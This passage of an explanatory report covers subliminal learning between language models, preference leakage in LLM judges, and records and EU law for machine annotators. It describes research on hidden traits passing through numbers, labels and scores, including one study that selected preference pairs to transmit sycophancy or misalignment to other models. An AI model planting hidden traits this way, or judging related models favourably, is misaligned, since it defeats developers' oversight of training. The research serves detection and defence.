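| "You are ChatGPT…" | Qwen's default | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest at middling LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the test prompt didn't match the training prompt. Switching on the LoRA matrices only at the word "Qwen", the model's name in the default prompt, recovered most of the effect, and switching them on everywhere except that word removed it. The researchers conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact of LoRA settings and context.

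Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose a mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They measured the average difference that the trait prompt makes to the teacher's activations, which gives a single direction, v. The student's change during training, measured the same way, became closely aligned with v, while a student of a neutral teacher had a similarity to v of only about 0.1.

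They then tested whether the direction v caused the trait to transfer. When they removed v from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the effect on the student disappeared. When they added v instead of using the prompt, the student still acquired the trait. Undoing the student's own change along its learned direction removed more than half of the trait, so the direction explains much of the effect, but not all of it.

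This account also helps explain which traits pass to the student. For each of 16 animals, the researchers added the animal's direction to an untrained model and measured how often the model preferred that animal. In Qwen2.5-7B, these rates had a correlation of 0.75 with the rates in the trained students. For four animals, adding the direction had no effect, and the corresponding students didn't acquire the preference either.

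The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of traits when they trained all the weights, though a weaker version of the direction sometimes still appeared. Nief and colleagues found that the single strongest component of the LoRA matrices was enough to produce most of the effect at ranks below 64, which fits the idea of one learned direction. The papers disagree partly about whether an effect that needs a particular training method should be called an "artefact".

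Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues did. Part of this disagreement may come from how subliminal learning is measured. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, recorded small changes in the probability of each answer instead of counting words in the replies, and found transfer between related traits in Llama 3.1 too.

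Even if the effect depends on LoRA, many developers could encounter it, because LoRA is a common way to train a model cheaply. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so outsiders can't tell whether the strong results there depend on LoRA. Both papers give some evidence that training all of a student's weights reduces the effect, but only for simple preferences in open models of about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

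### Related traits and later generations

A student may also acquire a trait that its teacher didn't have. Nief and colleagues noticed that models trained towards a preference for wolves often named the wolverine. Zhao and Zhong studied this systematically with sets of 30 cities, animals or colours. For each teacher, they measured how much training raised the student's log-probability of each of the 30 answers. A teacher that preferred emerald, for example, could raise the log-probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

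The teacher's own answer gained the most in 222 of 900 cases, compared with about 30 expected by chance, so the transfer was fairly specific. In the other 678 cases, a different answer gained more than the teacher's, and in 508 of those, at least one such answer came from the same group, such as another shade of green. A developer who tests a student only for the exact trait she suspects could therefore miss a related one.

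Developers also train models on the output of models that were themselves students. Vo and colleagues followed a preference for owls through ten generations of Qwen2.5-7B. Each generation was a fresh copy of the base model, trained only on numbers generated by the previous one. The first teacher mentioned owls in every answer, its students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. After the first generation, the rate fell by an average of about a tenth of its previous value per generation. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

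These rates come from three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their teachers' answers mostly passed the filter. In another chain, the teacher wrote so much text instead of numbers that few of its answers passed, and the trait died out. Vo and colleagues also describe a similar study by Roe and colleagues, in which seven traits held steady or weakened. In the rare runs where a trait grew stronger, the model's writing got worse. So far there is little evidence that such traits build up unnoticed from one generation to the next.

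A trait can persist without showing in a model's answers. When Vo and colleagues removed the default system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, though its activations were still shifted in the owl direction on every test question. They then measured one of these students' shift from the base model under the default prompt and added it to the untrained model, which began to mention owls even without the system prompt.

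### When the annotator returns only a preference

All of these teachers wrote text, which can carry far more information than a label. Ten random three-digit numbers carry about 100 bits, while a choice between two answers carries at most one. The studio's chat labels carry about 0.76 bits each when 22% of messages are toxic. Most messages would also get the same label from almost any annotator, as a death threat would, so a hidden trait could affect only the doubtful cases.

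Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested whether preferences alone are enough. A neutral student, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. Another copy of the model, acting as judge, calculated the log-probability of each sequence twice, once with a prompt saying that it loved a certain animal and once with a neutral prompt:

$$\text{score} = \log P(\text{sequence} \mid \text{animal prompt}) - \log P(\text{sequence} \mid \text{neutral prompt}).$$

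The highest-scoring sequence became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected answer. The student then trained on up to 30,000 such pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. A second student trained on the same pairs with the preferences reversed.

The two students answered 50 multiple-choice questions about their favourite animal. The normally trained student gave the judge's animal a higher probability than the other student did on 82% of questions for cats, 96% for lions and 52% for pandas. If no preference had passed, we would expect about 50%. The labels therefore passed on a preference for cats and lions, although the student had written every sequence itself.

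The paper's summary states that the traits strengthen over repeated rounds of training. That was true when students imitated the preferred sequences, but with DPO the effect was weaker in the second round for all three animals.

This judge was also unlike the ones developers use, because subtracting the neutral score leaves almost nothing in the labels except the bias. The researchers tried a more realistic judge that read two sequences and chose one. With the bias only in the judge's prompt, the figures fell to 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so if anything the students moved away from the judge's animal. With a judge fine-tuned to have the bias, the figures were 58–84% for lions and pandas but still 0–2% for cats. These results are weak evidence that an ordinary LLM judge passes on hidden traits, because the 50 questions are variations on one question put to the same two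 students, and a chance difference between two training runs could produce results as extreme as these.

None of these experiments tested class labels such as "toxic", the kind the studio's annotator returns. The effect should be weaker for such labels than in the preference experiment, because the text of a chat message limits the label far more than a list of random numbers limits a preference.

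### When the annotator returns a score

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's scores alone can pass a trait to a student. The students, two models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was the student's own base model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. Each list's score was the log-probability the judge assigned to it. Training compared eight attempts at the same prompt and made those with above-average scores more likely, so the student never saw any text written by the judge.

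To isolate the effect of the animal, the researchers trained students in pairs that differed only in which animal the judge preferred, for example elephants or tigers. They tested 46 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals. In 17 of these, the students' preferences differed in the same direction as their judges' preferences. The method used to identify these 17 keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%.

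The effects were small. The ratio between the probabilities of the two animals' names was typically about 7% higher in one student than in the other. The animal that students named changed in only two of the combinations, and these changes could be due to chance, given the number of tests. In another experiment, judges that favored harsh or rude answers shifted the students' descriptions of themselves, but by at most one percentage point on questions with two options. Some students shifted in the opposite direction from their judge.

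The first training step shows when a trait can pass. To a good approximation, the change in the student's preference is proportional to

$$\sum_c d(c)\,k(c),$$

where d(c) is half the difference between the two judges' standardised scores for list c, and k(c) is how far making that list more likely pushes the student towards the first judge's animal. Suppose d is 0.1 for one list and −0.1 for another, and k is 2 and −1. The sum is 0.3, so the preference moves towards the animal. If the judges' scores favoured the lists the other way round, the sum would be −0.3. A trait passes only if the judge happens to favour the lists that move this particular student.

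The traits left traces in the scores. When scoring invented words, judges tended to favour those that shared letters with the name of their animal. A careful analysis of the scores could find this pattern, but it accounted for only 0.4–4% of the judges' total effect, so an explanation could omit it and still reproduce the scores almost perfectly. Replacing the scores with their rank order didn't detectably change the transfer in the two combinations tested, so a ranking may be enough to pass on a trait.

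### Judges that favour their own students

A shared origin can also distort the test of a finished student. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, trained students on answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the students against each other. For each student, they compared its win rate with its own teacher as judge, W(own), and with the other student's teacher as judge, W(other):

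$$\text{excess} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} - \overline{W}}{\overline{W}}, \qquad \overline{W} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}.$$

If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons with GPT-4o as judge and 40% with Gemini as judge, its average win rate is 50%. Its win rate with GPT-4o as judge exceeds that average by 0.10 / 0.50, or 20%. The study's *preference leakage* score is the average of this excess for the two students.

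The score was 24–28% for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 16–22% for Llama and Gemini, but about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. Favouritism towards one's own student is therefore common but not universal, and all the large scores involve Gemini. The bias also shrank as the judge became less closely related to the teacher. These scores are for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relationship between judge and teacher | Preference leakage |
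|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Teacher descended from the judge | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same series from the same company | 8.9% |
| Different series from the same company | 2.8% |

Much of this leakage is visible, unlike the traits in the number experiments. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove differences in style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. A judge that favours a certain layout also uses it in its own writing and passes it to its student. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time.

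When the models supplied only preferences between answers and the students trained with DPO, the score fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. This fits the idea that preferences pass on much less than full answers do. The smallest students showed the most leakage, which matters to a studio planning to deploy a small model.

### Choosing the annotator and testing the student

The studio can reduce both problems by using an annotator unrelated to the student. In Kim and Choi's experiment, no combination showed transfer when the judge came from the other model family. The 16 tests with larger judges showed none either, although some of those judges came from the student's own family. These judges' scores still contained traces of the animal, but the judges favoured different lists from the ones that changed the student. The risk of hidden transfer therefore seems greatest when the annotator and student start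 as copies of the same model. The studio should use a third model, or preferably people, to judge the finished student.

Using an annotator unrelated to the student doesn't fully prevent traits from passing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to select 25,000 of 740,000 existing preference pairs that would pass on sycophancy or misalignment. Compared with training on a random selection, training on these pairs strengthened the trait in both OLMo and four unrelated models. The pairs contained ordinary language, which may carry a trait between models better than numbers do. The researchers searched for pairs with this effect, so an annotator with an accidental bias would probably do less harm. Still, a developer who uses an annotator to decide which examples to keep should treat it as a possible source of traits, even if it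 writes nothing. Changing the model family also doesn't prevent visible errors, since any student could learn the biased annotator's rule about dialect.

There is less evidence for using several annotators. With a majority vote among three, one annotator's hidden trait can change a label only when the other two disagree, but none of these studies tested that. In the closest experiment, Li and colleagues mixed one model's answers with answers from people or other models. Leakage fell in line with that model's share of the data, and no share was small enough to be clearly safe. Kim and Choi also trained both students in a pair on the average of their two judges' scores, and the difference between the students disappeared. This is expected, since both students received the same reward, and it doesn't rule out that a trait shared by both judges could pass to the students.

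Testing the student is useful with any kind of annotator, but the test needs a comparison. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes a suitable one, a control student trained in the same way on data from a teacher without the trait. The researchers measure how much more often the other student prefers its teacher's favorite animal than the control does. They also test unrelated prompts, such as arithmetic, in case training has made the animal's name more likely everywhere. The studio could train its control student on labels from people or from an unrelated annotator.

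The studio should test its assistant with the exact system prompt that players will use, with the one used in training, and with none, because the owl preference disappeared when the prompt changed. The results on related traits suggest that it should also ask about traits close to the one it suspects. Comparing activations could reveal a trait that doesn't show in the answers, but only if the studio already has a direction for that trait.

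The chat filter needs less testing for hidden traits than the assistant does. It can only mark a message as toxic or harmless, so a hidden trait could do harm only by changing those decisions. The studio can check for such changes by running the filter on gold-labelled messages from live chat. The assistant writes free text on any subject, so no set of test questions can cover every trait it might have picked up.

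## What to record about a machine annotator

A studio that trains its own chat filter can look up which model labelled the messages. If it sells the filter to a second studio, the buyer can test the filter on its own chat, but it needs the seller's records to learn that a language model supplied the labels, that this annotator mislabelled most harmless messages in one dialect, and whether the annotator and the filter share a base model.

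Hohensinner and colleagues warn that training on another model's output adds a second layer of unknown sources, because the developers of leading models keep their training data secret. The studio can't identify those sources for a model it rents, but it can document everything it did with the model.

### The model, the prompt and the settings

A useful record starts with the exact version of the annotator, preferably a dated snapshot, because a supplier may sell several versions under one name. In their April 2026 guide to reproducible annotation, Fang and colleagues also advise keeping the prompt, the settings, the time of each request, and a log of every text sent and every label and reason returned. They consider it insufficient to keep only the final prompt, because small revisions can change the labels substantially. The definition of toxicity also belongs in the record, because Casanova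 and colleagues found that swapping one definition for another could change accuracy considerably.

The record should also include the number of prompts the studio tried. Suppose it tests 20 prompts on the same 1,000 gold labels, and all 20 are really 92% accurate. If their errors were unrelated, the top score would be about 93.6% by luck. Real prompts share many errors, so the top score would be lower, but it would still overstate the annotator's accuracy. Fang and colleagues recommend keeping the gold labels out of prompt development and deciding on the required accuracy before starting.

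The main setting is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a high temperature, the annotator may label the same message differently on a second run. If the studio takes a majority vote over several runs, it should record the number of runs and how the votes split, so a reader can see which labels had narrow majorities.

### When a rented model changes or disappears

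A supplier can change a rented model without notice, and older versions may become unavailable. The studio then can't reproduce its labels, even with the same prompt and settings. It can still fit a surrogate to the stored labels, but it can't test the surrogate's rules against the original model on new or edited text.

A model update partway through a job causes a different problem, because an audit done before the update doesn't cover the labels made after it. Suppose the studio labels 60,000 messages and its audit finds that 8% of the labels are wrong. The supplier then updates the model under the same name, and the studio labels the remaining 40,000. If the updated model gets 15% of labels wrong, the error rate for the whole collection is 10.8%, but the studio still reports 8%.

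The studio can watch for such changes by sending the same 500 messages every week. If about five labels normally differ from one run to the next and 25 differ this week, the supplier has probably changed something. The studio can then use the time stored with each request to find the labels that need a new audit.

An open model that the studio runs itself avoids most of this. Fang and colleagues recommend preserving the exact weights, the runtime configuration and the quantisation settings, which specify how coarsely the software rounds the weights to save memory. But a large model needs expensive hardware and people who can run it.

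### Results, explanations and later changes

The gold-label results should show false alarms and misses separately for each group of messages, with the number of gold labels used for each figure. A buyer can then estimate how accurate the labels will be for its own mix of players, which it can't do from an overall accuracy of 92%. The record should also specify who assigned the gold labels and whether they saw the annotator's label first.

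The record of an explanation should include the method that produced it, the explanation's fidelity in each group, and the fidelity of a simple alternative, such as always answering "not toxic". If the studio tested whether the supposed cause changes the label, the record should include the result. It should also list the known failures and the properties the studio tested without finding an effect. Without that second list, a reader can't tell whether spelling has no influence on the labels or nobody checked.

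If people drop or correct labels before training, the studio should keep the original labels, the final ones and the reason for each group of changes.

Finally, the record should list every student model trained on the labels and the version it used. When someone later finds a fault, the studio can identify the models to retrain.

### A specimen record

This record describes the biased annotator from the game-chat example. A dagger (†) marks details invented for the specimen.

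| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Annotator | ExampleLM, snapshot of 2 March 2026†, rented |
| Dates of use | 9–11 March 2026† |
| Input | Definition of toxicity, the message, and the preceding ten seconds of chat |
| Prompt | Version 7 of 7†; all versions on file† |
| Settings | Temperature 0†, one run per message† |
| Output | 100,000 labels, 30% of them "toxic" |
| Gold labels | 1,000 random messages; moderators labelled them without seeing the annotator's labels†; none used to write the prompt† |
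| Errors, all messages | 80 false alarms, no misses (92% accurate) |
| Errors by group | Dialect: 80 in about 100. Other messages: 0 in about 900 |
| Explanation | Follows the studio's definition, but also marks messages in the dialect as toxic |
| Method | Decision tree fitted to the errors in the audit† |
| Fidelity | 99% overall, 90% in the dialect |
| Fidelity of alternatives | Definition alone: 92% overall, 20% in the dialect. Always "not toxic": 70% and 10% |
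| Test of the cause | Speakers wrote 200 harmless messages with and without the dialect†. The annotator marked 178 of the dialect versions as toxic, and none of the others† |
| Not tested | Sarcasm†, languages other than English† |
| Human changes | Moderators relabelled all 10,000 dialect messages, creating label set 2† |
| Students | Filter 1: label set 1, withdrawn†. Filter 2: label set 2, in use†. Both receive only the message, and neither shares a base model with the annotator† |

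The fidelity figures follow from the audit. The explanation predicts "toxic" for every dialect message and the gold label for every other message. It is wrong only on the ten or so dialect messages that the annotator did not label toxic, so it matches about 990 of the 1,000 labels. The definition alone is wrong on all 80 false alarms.

The second studio can use this record to decide what to test. It should avoid Filter 1 and check Filter 2 on sarcastic messages. If its players write in Spanish, the studio knows that nobody has tested the annotator on Spanish.

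It probably shouldn't receive the full logs, which contain players' messages. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to anonymise or redact such logs before releasing them.

### What EU law asks about high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act sets data requirements for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include systems used in listed areas, such as hiring, and systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. A model that reads chest X-rays for doctors is probably high-risk, but a game-chat filter probably isn't.

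Article 10 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to manage their training, validation and test data appropriately, including during "annotation" and "labelling". Providers must also state their assumptions about what the data measure, examine the data for biases likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and address any they find. The data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The article doesn't distinguish between labels from people and labels from machines.

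*Annex IV*, also on the Commission's website, lists what the technical documentation must contain, including datasheets that cover the data's origin, how the provider obtained and selected it, and the "labelling procedures". Machine-learning researchers proposed datasheets as a voluntary practice in 2018, before language models were common annotators, so the format wasn't designed to record a model's version or prompt. But the documentation must also describe how the provider used pre-trained systems or tools from third parties, which seems to cover a rented annotator. It must also include accuracy figures for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used, though these describe the finished system, not the annotator.

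Neither text requires an explanation of the annotator. A provider could describe how a language model labelled the data and report a bias check by group without finding out why the model assigned those labels. The annex does call for information on measures that help users interpret a system's outputs, but "system" here again means the finished system.

These duties don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed areas of use and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. A system already on the market by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the regulation also simplifies documentation for smaller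 companies.

### What providers of general-purpose models must publish

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, must separately publish a summary of their training content. On the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), they must state whether they created synthetic data to train the model directly on another model's outputs, such as through distillation or AI feedback. If so, they must name any general-purpose models on the market that they used and link to those models' summaries where available. For other models, including their own unreleased ones, they must give some information, which can include a general description of those models' training data.

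The form leaves out AI that cleans or enriches data. A provider has to report a language model that it uses to grade answers during reinforcement learning, but probably doesn't have to report the same model if it uses it to pick out well-written web pages for training, although those choices also affect what the student learns. In a separate section, the provider gives a general description of how it removes illegal content, including any classifiers it uses.

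If a third party has published the data, the provider lists it under publicly available datasets instead, and has to name only datasets that exceed 3% of all the public data of the same type used in training. For a model trained on 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens per pair, a public set as big as the 378,341 preference pairs used to train OLMo 2 would contain about 0.4 billion tokens, so a provider could train on it without naming it or the model that graded the answers.

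The form doesn't require providers to give the annotator's prompt, accuracy or known biases, or to explain its choices. The European Commission designed the form mainly to help copyright holders and others exercise their legal rights, and says it protects commercially sensitive details of how providers curate data and train models. The Act also requires technical documentation from these providers. According to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, this documentation must cover the type and provenance of the data and the methods of curating it, so it too describes the procedure.

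The duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### What developers have disclosed so far

Providers were slow to publish these summaries. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only five by 12 January 2026, none from a major provider. Coverage has since improved but remains incomplete. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, the AI Accountability Lab found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol.

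OpenAI, Meta and xAI report training GPT-5.5, Muse Spark and Grok 4.5, respectively, on synthetic data. These reports don't show how much each model learned from other models, because the synthetic data could be a few thousand written answers or millions of graded ones.

A summary may also cover several versions of a model. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the types and quantities of training data for that model "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", so a studio that used Astra as an annotator would still have to record which release produced its labels.

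Voluntary disclosure can provide more detail, but it is uneven. Blankvoort and colleagues cite an analysis of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. It found that only 44.2% of models had a model card, a short document describing a model and its uses. OpenAI's account of the goblins omits what kind of scorer produced the reward, whereas Xiao and Aranguri could trace OLMo 2's habit to its grader because they had the preference pairs and knew how the developers had made them.
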